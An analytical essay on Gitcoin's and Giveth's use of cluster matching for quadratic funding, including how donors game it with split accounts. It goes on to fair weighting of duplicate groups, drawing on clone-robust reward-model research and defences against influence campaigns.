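The crowdfunding platform Gitcoin has used connection-oriented cluster matching since late 2023. It had no register of its donors' groups, so it had to infer them from other data. Its choice of data largely determined whose donations received a subsidy.

The managers of each Gitcoin funding round could choose quadratic funding, cluster matching or a weighted average of the two. Miller and colleagues count 38 rounds up to 2025, which distributed about $4.5 million in subsidies. Managers chose cluster matching or the average in 32 of them, which gave out about $4 million. The paper reports an adoption rate of 89%, which matches the share of the money; the share of rounds is 84%. The totals are uncertain, because Gitcoin had already put the amount at over $5.5 million in October 2024. Gitcoin also ran some of the rounds itself and its staff promoted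 the method, which weakens adoption as evidence of managers' preferences.

### Why the first version gave nearly equal results

The original formula took an extra square root of gifts from connected donors, and Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much that the formula often applied this root to every gift. Suppose two projects have donors from the same groups, but one project's donors each give 100 times as much. That project would draw 100 times the subsidy without the extra roots, but only 10 times as much if they applied to every gift.

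Employees, round managers and grantees disliked the flat results, though Miller and colleagues know this only from casual conversations. The revised formula dropped the extra roots.

Cluster matching produced flatter results than quadratic funding. In the discussion of Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results*, from May 2024, Miller agreed that this was usually true with the settings then in use, and said the designers could change them if the community wanted a closer link between donations and subsidies. Gitcoin's *gg21 ccn climate solutions retrospective* reports that the managers of a climate round blended the two methods after cluster matching flattened the results in tests.

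A flatter result could be better or worse, depending on which projects gain. In three rounds whose results Gitcoin published in December 2023, the switch from quadratic funding moved about $175,000 of a $600,000 pool from some projects to others, according to its *GG19 Program Round Results*. The biggest losers included projects that taught people how to collect free cryptocurrency, whose donors may have expected a reward. *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, a post by Miller and Gitcoin's data lead, Umar Khan, reports that money generally moved toward more legitimate projects. But a Gitcoin team member had assigned the legitimacy scores, from 1 to 5, and Miller and Khan call them a rough approximation.

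### Finding the groups

Gitcoin first looked for membership records. Many of its donors use blockchains, which are public ledgers, and two services let people publish on them the events they have attended and the organizations they belong to. Only about 20% of donors had published any such record, which was too few to work with.

Gitcoin then tried grouping donors who supported exactly the same set of projects and applying cluster match to those groups, as its *Ratify the Results of GG18* describes. This needs no outside data, but it is easy to game. The four employees who each give 1 unit to their employer's project would draw no subsidy if they supported nothing else. If each also gives a hundredth of a unit to a different second project, they fall into four groups and draw the full 12 units that quadratic funding would pay. With only ten projects in a round, 512 different sets include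 the employer's project, so 512 colluding donors could all appear unrelated.

Gitcoin finally made each project a group, with its donors as members. A donor's membership fraction is the share of their donations that goes to that project. Someone who gives 6 units to a temple, 3 to a school and 1 to a bridge has membership fractions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in those groups. Under the revised formula, the employees' trick earns them a subsidy of about 0.12 units instead of 12, because a gift of a hundredth of a unit creates a membership of about 1%.

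Donation records still can't show who is acting independently. Miller and Khan prove that any rule that uses only these records to subsidize broad support must sometimes reward one person for posing as several. Suppose that under some rule nobody could ever gain by splitting a donation among several accounts. Ana and Eli could then draw no more subsidy than a single person who made both their gifts, because in the records they might be that person's two accounts. The same argument applies to each additional donor, so all the donors together could draw no more than one donor can. A single donor draws no subsidy, so the group would draw none either.

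Miller and Khan also tested how much a project could gain if its donors split their donations across extra accounts. Using data from a round with about 4,000 donors, they divided the donations of each project's ten largest donors among as many as 100 accounts per donor. Under cluster matching, 1,000 extra accounts raised a project's share of the pool by at most 0.2 percentage points. They tried several ways of splitting the donations but warn that others may work better.

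### Donors who support only one project

When projects are used as groups, everyone who gives to the temple belongs to the temple's group. The comparison between that group and the school's depends on people who belong to the school's group but not the temple's. None of them has given to the temple, so the comparison adds nothing to its subsidy. The temple's whole subsidy has to come from comparisons between other projects that its donors support, and a donor who gives only to the temple adds no subsidy.

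Suppose Ana and Eli are the temple's only donors and each has 16 units to give.

| How Ana and Eli each divide 16 units | Temple's subsidy, quadratic funding | Temple's subsidy, revised formula |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 to the temple | 32 | 0 |
| 15 to the temple, 1 to another project, different for each | 30 | 1.9 |
| 8 to the temple, 8 to another project, different for each | 16 | 8 |
| 8 to the temple, 8 to the same school | 16 | 0 |
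| 8 to the temple, 2 to each of four other projects, all different | 16 | 32 |

The last row shows the advantage of multiple memberships. Ana and Eli give the temple no more than in the two rows above, but spreading their other gifts over more projects raises the temple's subsidy to twice what quadratic funding would pay.

These amounts come from the published formula, before any scaling to fit the pool. By May 2024 Gitcoin's software also used indirect connections between donors, so its results would differ from these. Miller told grantees that the software still favored donors who supported several projects over those who supported one. Both Gitcoin and Giveth, a donation platform that also uses the method, advise projects to ask their supporters to donate to other projects as well.

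### What round managers thought

Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer round managers for 15 to 60 minutes each. They chose people they hadn't spoken to before. They left out Gitcoin's employees, who might want to praise the platform, and donors and grantees, who might prefer whichever formula gave their projects more. They asked open questions about what each manager liked and disliked.

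Six of the eight said that quadratic funding rewarded popularity too much. All eight thought that cluster matching distributed money better, and five said that it gave a clearer signal of what would benefit their community as a whole. But one of them objected that the formula penalizes people who follow projects for years and independently agree on which are best. In the fourth row of the table, for example, Ana and Eli may never have met, but because they chose the same two projects, neither project gets a subsidy. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, lists the difference between healthy coordination and collusion among the questions that remain unsolved after six years of experiments.

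Half of the managers worried that cluster matching would give people less reason to take part. Under quadratic funding, a one-dollar donation might bring in a hundred dollars, and projects worked hard to recruit donors. Two managers saw an advantage in cluster matching because donors and grantees had to look beyond a single project.

Eight people are a small sample, and because the questions were open-ended, a manager who didn't mention fairness may still have cared about it. The researchers were also evaluating their own invention, and one of them worked part-time for Gitcoin while designing the revised version. The managers had no money at stake, which makes them more impartial than grantees but less likely to notice who lost.

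### What grantees thought

Grantees complained more under cluster matching. In the discussion of Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), one participant asked why a project with 41 contributors and about $80 in donations had received $5,298 in subsidy, while another with 79 contributors and $250 had received $356. A team that had recruited many first-time donors came fifth in its round by number of contributors but 22nd by subsidy. Gitcoin replied that the formula favors projects whose donors come from various communities, and that people who give to only one project count for less.

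The data partly support this explanation. In the May 2024 results, the project BerryLab ranked 20th in its round for donations and 46th for subsidy. A reply in the same thread compared its top 50 donors with those of a project that had fewer contributors but did better. BerryLab's top 50 had together supported 34 of the round's 153 projects, while the other project's top 50 had supported 152.

Identity checks can also reduce a project's subsidy. According to Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), a project called Recon ranked fifth in its round for donations and 28th for subsidy. Only nine of its donations, worth about $150, qualified for matching. Four of the nine came from people who gave to no other project, so cluster matching reduced the subsidy further.

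It is hard to tell whether cluster matching has driven donors away. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* counts 28,190 donors in late 2024, 9,991 in April 2025 and 1,286 in October 2025. The number of projects also fell, from 496 to 235 to 64, but so did the number of donors per project, from about 57 to 43 to 20. Gitcoin's own rounds used cluster matching on all three dates, so its introduction can't have caused the decline, though it might have discouraged projects from recruiting donors over time. The retrospective mentions donor fatigue, unstable markets and the move to Giveth's platform in October 2025.

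### Simulations without overlap

Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 donors, in five groups of five, deciding how much to give to a single project. They varied how much the donors cared about each other, whether they cared only about their own group or about everyone equally, and how much members of a group agreed about the project's value. For each combination they ran 50 trials, calculated what everyone would give once nobody wanted to change their donation, and compared the total benefit minus cost with the highest possible.

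Cluster matching reportedly did better than both quadratic funding and plain donations at every level of concern for others tested. It also did well when people's sympathies didn't follow the groups, which matters because a sponsor's list of groups will always be partly wrong.

But each simulated donor belongs to exactly one group, so there are no shared members to leave out or divide between groups, and the revised formula gives the same result as the simpler cluster match. The simulations therefore test whether pooling gifts by group helps, not whether the formula handles someone like Ana well. They also involve only one project and unlimited money, so they leave out the competition for a fixed pool that caused much of the trouble at Gitcoin.

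Pooling can also leave projects underfunded when people are selfish. If Ana and Eli belonged only to R and neither cared about the other's benefit, their temple would draw no subsidy and would stop at 6 units, half the best amount. Miller and colleagues conclude that their method does at least as well as quadratic funding even in the setting quadratic funding was designed for. But they didn't test wholly selfish donors, for whom quadratic funding is already optimal.

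### Losing influence by disclosing a membership

Before settling on donation data, Miller considered using identity markers from Gitcoin Passport, which people collect to show that an account belongs to a real person. In a forum thread, *How Much Does Plural QF Reduce Collusion Compared to Normal QF?*, he said that claiming a new marker could lower a donor's influence under the original formula, so donors might avoid claiming some. This would also weaken the defense against fake accounts, which relies on the markers. He said he was changing the algorithm so that claiming more markers would always help, and expected it to lose some mathematical properties as a result.

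The published revision doesn't fully achieve this, since disclosing a second group can still lower a project's subsidy, as it did for $b$ in the earlier example. Miller and colleagues leave open how to get people to report their groups truthfully, but note that some sponsors can use an independent record instead, such as a company's list of departments.

When projects serve as groups, donors don't have to declare their memberships because the platform records their gifts, but they can still change where they give. If Eli supports the school and Ana wants to support it too, she may give to a clinic instead so that the temple keeps its subsidy. Her recorded memberships would then reflect her response to the formula as well as her interests.

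### Giveth and the 2026 security round

Giveth adopted cluster matching in May 2024. Because grantees had little time to learn about it, the first round based 80% of each project's subsidy on cluster matching and 20% on quadratic funding. Giveth's *Galactic Giving Round Results* (2024) reports that 73 of the 96 projects got more than they would have under quadratic funding alone, 21 got less and two got the same. In October 2025, Giveth also ran two rounds for Gitcoin, with $300,000 in subsidies.

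In April and May 2026, Giveth helped run a much larger round for projects that improve the security of Ethereum, a blockchain with its own currency, ETH. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026) reports that 3,934 people donated more than $315,000 and that 134 projects shared the matching pool. EtherWorld was a media partner of Giveth, and it praises the formula for how it is meant to work but does not compare results.

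The organizers gave verified security professionals four times the normal weight, and 172 of the 200 who qualified took part. Like the planners who set aside an extra share for altruists, they decided openly that one group's members should count for more. They also capped each project at 5% of the pool, guaranteed each about a third of an ETH and excluded suspected fake accounts, so we can't tell from the final amounts what cluster matching contributed. Giveth's *A Month Focused on Ethereum Security* links to a public dashboard where anyone can change the settings and see how the results change, which would make it easier to separate these effects.

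### From projects to nations and religions

These rounds subsidized projects and didn't divide what people were owed, so the round managers' approval has little bearing on whether Ana should receive more than Cai.

Gitcoin's difficulty in finding groups is more relevant. Even among people used to publishing records about themselves, only a fifth had a usable record. An allocator could get nationality from official registers and some religious memberships from a census, but nobody keeps a register of moral views. If the allocator inferred those views from the causes people support, it would use the same choices twice, first to decide that Ana and Ben hold V and then to decide how much their support for V's projects should count. Gitcoin already has this problem, because donors' gifts determine both their groups and the subsidy.

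The donors who did worst at Gitcoin resemble Cai, who has one recognized group, or a believer whose religion takes up most of their life. Gitcoin advises against the method for tight-knit groups and says it may be difficult for highly focused communities, a description that fits many religions. A donor can solve the problem by giving a few dollars to other projects, but a believer can't reasonably join a second religion to make support for the first one count, and few people can acquire another nationality. If an allocator used this formula for nations and religions, the advantage would go mostly to people who already belonged to several groups.

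A simulation could test this directly by giving some of the 25 donors a second or third group. It could hold everyone's donations and preferences fixed and measure how much each added membership changes a person's influence on the result.

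## Groups with nearly the same members

Suppose N2 has a national church whose only members are Eli and Fay. The church asks the allocator to recognize it as a separate group, and the allocator agrees.

Under full counting there are now twelve memberships, worth 10 units each instead of 12. Eli's total rises from 24 units to 30 and Fay's from 12 to 20. Ana's falls from 36 to 30, Ben's from 24 to 20, and Cai's and Dee's from 12 to 10 each. The members of N2 gain 14 units in total by registering the same community twice.

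Equal fractions at both steps prevent that gain, because everyone still receives 20 units. But Eli used to count as half a member of N2 and half a member of R, and he now counts as a third of a member in each of N2, the church and R. Groups made up only of Eli and Fay now get two thirds of his units instead of half, and they still get all of Fay's. N2 and the church therefore direct 33.3 units between them, up from the 30 that N2 directed alone. The extra 3.3 units come entirely from R, which falls from 16.7 units to 13.3 even if Eli cares about it as much as before. A second church with the same two members would reduce R to 11.7 units, slightly too few for its 12-unit temple.

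Separate pots for each kind of group don't solve the problem either. If the allocator classes the church as a religion, Eli counts as having two religions and R gets only half of his 6⅔ units from that pot, so R's share falls from 13.3 units to 10.

Duplicate groups also distort estimates of what people think. Suppose Eli and Fay want a canal and the other four don't, so support is one third. An allocator who averages the groups' levels of support, weighted by their full sizes, gets 30% before the church is recognized and 42% afterwards, although nobody has changed their mind. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work on making AI models reflect human disagreement, warns about this kind of average. The formula is valid when every person belongs to exactly one group, and it fails when people belong to several. Using membership fractions for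 both the group sizes and the averages within groups would give one third both before and after the church is recognized.

### Why a copy takes weight from other groups

The softmax rule, which sets a person's fractions by how productively they work with the other members of each group, has the same weakness. Suppose Eli works equally well with Fay and with Ana. His signals for N2 and R are then equal, so each group gets half of him. If we add the church, which has the same other member as N2, its signal is also the same and each of the three groups gets a third. The combined fraction for N2 and its church is then two thirds, up from one half for N2 alone, whatever the value of $\beta$.

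In general, if a group has a fraction $p$ of someone and the allocator recognizes an exact copy of it, the two together get

$$\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Adding a copy of a group doubles the odds in the group's favor, from $p : (1-p)$ to $2p : (1-p)$. In the committee example, Finance had 0.56 of legislator 3. If the legislature set up a second committee with the same members, the two together would have 0.71 of that legislator, and Rules' share would drop from 0.19 to 0.13.

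Riday and colleagues show that the even split between two groups with identical members changes gradually as their memberships diverge. If one group has an extra member with whom the person has an interaction term of 0.05, the fractions become 0.51 and 0.49. Riday and colleagues don't discuss what happens to a third group.

Riday and colleagues require the ratio between two groups' fractions to stay the same when a third group is added. N2 and R must therefore still have equal fractions after the church is added, and the church must get the same fraction because its signal equals N2's. Each group gets a third because of this requirement rather than the exponential function, and the arctangent rule would give the same result.

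Economists know this problem from the study of choice. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) traces the standard example to Gérard Debreu, who raised it in 1960 against a model with the same ratio requirement. A traveler is equally likely to take the train or a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The new bus shouldn't make the traveler less likely to take the train, but the model lowers that probability from one half to one third.

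### Copied answers in AI training

Developers often use a model of this type to train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns from their choices to predict how much people will like an answer. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) uses guesses about someone's favorite pet to illustrate the difficulty. If "dog" and "cat" each have a probability of one half, adding "feline" to the list reduces the probability of "dog" to one third.

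Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, under the standard method for training a reward model, adding an answer almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the scores of the others. This holds even with enough comparisons to know exactly how often people prefer each answer to every other.

Procaccia and colleagues ran a case study with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and it also simulated three types of annotator. The first type, 40% of the population, ranked romance first, art second and food third. The second, 30%, ranked food first, romance second and art third. The third, also 30%, ranked art first, food second and romance third. They collected 1,000 comparisons, then another 1,000 in which some descriptions focused on restaurants, a near-copy of food. The topic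 with the highest average reward changed from romance to art.

The arithmetic behind this is fairly simple, because the standard method ranks answers by how often they win on average. If annotators always choose the topic they like better and treat restaurants exactly like food, the win rates are:

| Topic | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Average, three topics | Average with restaurants added |
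|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | – | 70% | 40% | 55% | 50% |
| Art | 30% | – | 70% | 50% | 57% |
| Food | 60% | 30% | – | 45% | 47% |

Copying food helped art much more than it helped food, because art usually beats food and so gets more easy wins when there are more answers about food. With the church, by contrast, copying N2 benefits N2.

Procaccia and colleagues correct for copies by weighting each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Similar answers split the possible answers near them, so each counts for less. With this correction, the scores in the case study stayed roughly the same when the restaurant descriptions were added, and romance still scored highest. They prove that the correction works in general if people feel similarly about similar answers. They caution that one staged example can't show how common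 near-copies are in real training data.

These results concern copied answers rather than copied groups. Both runs used the same population of annotators, and no annotator counted twice. Only the idea that similar items should share weight carries over to the church.

### What a good sharing rule requires

Procaccia and colleagues' method of dividing the territory can give near-copies very unequal weights. In one of their examples, three answers sit at three corners of a square and have weights of 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. When they add a near-copy beside the third, the copy gets 39.5% and the original drops to 2.5%, because the copy is on the side with the open territory. An allocator that treated groups this way might give a church with one member more than N2 almost all the weight the two had to share.

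Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticize this inequality and set out what a better rule should do. They start from a set of items and a distance between every two of them, and look for weights that add up to one. Their requirements, in simplified form, are:

- **Positivity:** every item gets some weight.
- **Symmetry:** items whose positions are interchangeable, judging by the distances alone, get equal weight.
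- **Fairness among clones:** items that are very close together get nearly equal weight.
- **Continuity:** moving the items slightly changes their weights only slightly.
- **Locality:** adding a near-copy of an item hardly affects the weight of anything farther from it than a chosen distance $\alpha$.

Locality makes the rule clone-proof. A stricter version would require any cluster of near-copies to have the same total weight as a single item in its place. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this conflicts with the other requirements. Suppose one item is far away and three are close together, so that the three share half the weight. If the three are equally far apart, symmetry gives each a sixth. But if two are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as copies of a single item, so the third gets a quarter and the two get an eighth each. These weights stay the same however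 close together all three are, which breaks fairness among clones. Locality avoids the conflict by allowing nearby items to gain weight from each other and protecting only those farther away.

Their main construction is a kind of vote:

1. Choose a radius $r$ and draw a ball of that radius around every item.
2. Treat every point inside at least one ball as a voter.
3. Have each voter split one vote equally among the items within distance $r$.
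4. Set each item's weight to its share of all the votes.

In one example, three items lie on a line at positions 0, 10 and 11, and voters can reach any item within a distance of 2. With one vote per unit of length, the first item gets all 4 votes between −2 and 2. Voters between 9 and 12 can reach both of the other items and split their votes, while those from 8 to 9 and from 12 to 13 can reach only one. Each of these two items therefore gets 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 votes. Out of 9 votes, the weights are 44%, 28% and 28%. The close pair has 56% of the weight, compared with 67% if all items counted equally and 50% if the two were exact copies.

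Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that this rule meets all five requirements when distance is measured in a straight line. It can fail the symmetry requirement with other distances, including city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis. This is a problem for groups because the obvious distance between two groups, the number of people who belong to only one of them, is a city-block distance between their membership lists.

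### A rule for any distance

Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, solve this with a method that works for any distance, and they allow exact copies at distance zero. It replaces the balls with a network of links:

1. Choose a threshold and link every two items whose distance is no greater.
2. Put two items in the same class if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other items.
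3. Give every class an equal share of the weight, and split it equally within the class.
4. Repeat this for all thresholds from zero to $\alpha$ and average the results.

The third step is the simplest of several rules that would work. A near-copy links to the same items as the original at almost every threshold, so the two nearly always share the weight of one class.

Berriaud and colleagues designed the method for social media, where an influence campaign can post many variants of one message. They simulated a feed of 26 posts and added 20 variants of one of them. With equal weights the campaign took up almost half the feed, but with the new weights it took up about as much as a few independent posts. They also proved an upper limit on the campaign's share that depends on how different the variants are but not on how many there are.

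The allocator can apply the method to groups if it measures distance by membership. One option is to count the people who belong to exactly one of two groups and divide by the number who belong to at least one. Groups with identical members are at distance 0, and groups with no members in common are at distance 1. N2 and its church are at distance 0. N1 and V are at distance 1/2, because V consists of two of N1's four members. Every other pair is at distance 2/3 or more.

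With $\alpha$ set to 1/2, N2 and the church form one class, and N1, R and V are each in a class of their own. N1, R and V each get a weight of 1/4, and N2 and the church each get 1/8. The allocator can then divide each person among their groups in proportion to these weights. Eli counts as half in R and a quarter in each of N2 and the church, and Fay counts as half in each of her two groups.

| Group | Equal fractions, no church | Equal fractions, with church | Shared weights, with church |
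|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| N2 | 30 | 16.7 | 15 |
| Church | – | 16.7 | 15 |
| R | 16.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| V | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

N2 and the church together direct 30 units again, and R regains what it lost. Adding ten more churches with the same members would not change these amounts.

Under the averaged rule, the discount shrinks gradually as two groups' memberships diverge. If the church also admitted Dee, it would be at distance 1/3 from N2, and the two groups together would have 62% of Eli, between the 50% for an exact copy and the 67% under equal fractions. In a nation of 100 people whose church had 99 of them, the two groups' combined share of someone like Eli would be 50.4%, if the other groups were as far apart as before. A simpler rule could merge only groups with identical members, but a church could then avoid the discount by admitting one outsider.

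Berriaud and colleagues warn that an attacker can place copies at a distance just above $\alpha$, and groups could do this too. Suppose Eli and Fay split the church into two churches of one member each. Each new church has half of N2's members, so it is at distance 1/2 from N2 and is not discounted. Two thirds of Eli again goes to groups made up only of people from N2.

Raising $\alpha$ to 1 would not catch the two small churches, because each is linked to a different set of groups. But it would make V share weight with N1. In the version with a single church, V's share would fall from 16.7 units to 16.1, and R's would rise to 17.8. Like each small church, V contains half of a nation, and its members oppose the dam that the rest of N1 wants. The rule would treat V as partly a duplicate of N1 despite this disagreement.

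A group that loses weight will want to know why. Berriaud and colleagues measure how much weight two items share by adding a hypothetical copy of one and seeing how much weight the other loses. With this measure, the allocator could tell N2 that it would lose half its weight if an exact copy of it were added. They first tried removing items instead, but proved that for every rule of this type there is some network in which removing one item lowers the weight of another. So withdrawing recognition from one group could lower another group's weight.

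### Same members, different claims

N2 and its church have the same members, but they may do different things. N2 might run a school in its own language while the church maintains a place of worship, and neither can replace the other. The distance between their membership lists is zero, which doesn't show whether the church has a purpose of its own or exists only to collect a second share.

In the example, the discount does little harm even if the church's claim is genuine. With it, N2 and the church have 15 units each instead of 16.7, so each can still afford a building that costs 12. But if each building cost 16, they could afford them only without the discount. The extra money would come from R, and whether R should give it up depends on how the church's project compares with the temple, not on who belongs to which group.

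Berriaud and colleagues face a similar objection about posts. Their simulated feed included six similar posts by independent users, and their method discounted those along with the campaign. They concede that any such defense will penalize genuine agreement that looks like coordination. This may be acceptable for a news feed, since readers gain little from seeing one opinion six times. It is harder to accept for groups, because a church may provide something that the nation doesn't.

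Comparing members can also miss real duplicates. Suppose the allocator gives every moral view an equal share because it doesn't know which is right. If people in two countries register the same view under two names, the groups have no members in common and the distance between them is 1. The view then gets two shares, although the allocator has no more reason to believe it than before.

Berriaud and colleagues leave the choice of distance to whoever uses the method, and say that it should be transparent and agreed. For moral views, the allocator could compare what the views recommend. For nations and religions, it could calculate one distance from membership and another from what the groups ask for, and use the larger. Two groups would then share weight only if they had nearly the same members and wanted nearly the same things. N1 and V would not share weight, because they disagree about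 the dam. But Eli and Fay could get around this test, because they write the requests of both N2 and the church and can easily make them sound different. Past spending would be better evidence, since faking it means giving something up, but a new group has no past spending.

Much of the dispute goes away if people declare their own fractions. If Eli wants half his units to go to R, he can say so no matter how many churches the allocator recognizes. If the church matters to him apart from the nation, he can give it more. Overlap then matters mainly for people who make no declaration. For them, shared weights seem a better default than equal fractions, because a longer list of groups is not evidence that someone's priorities have changed.

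Under full counting, Eli's preferences can't settle whether to recognize the church, because recognizing it takes 2 units each from Cai and Dee, who have no say in how Eli divides himself. The allocator has to judge whether the church does something that N2 could not do with its existing share. It seems reasonable to ask the church to show this before it receives a second share for the same two people.
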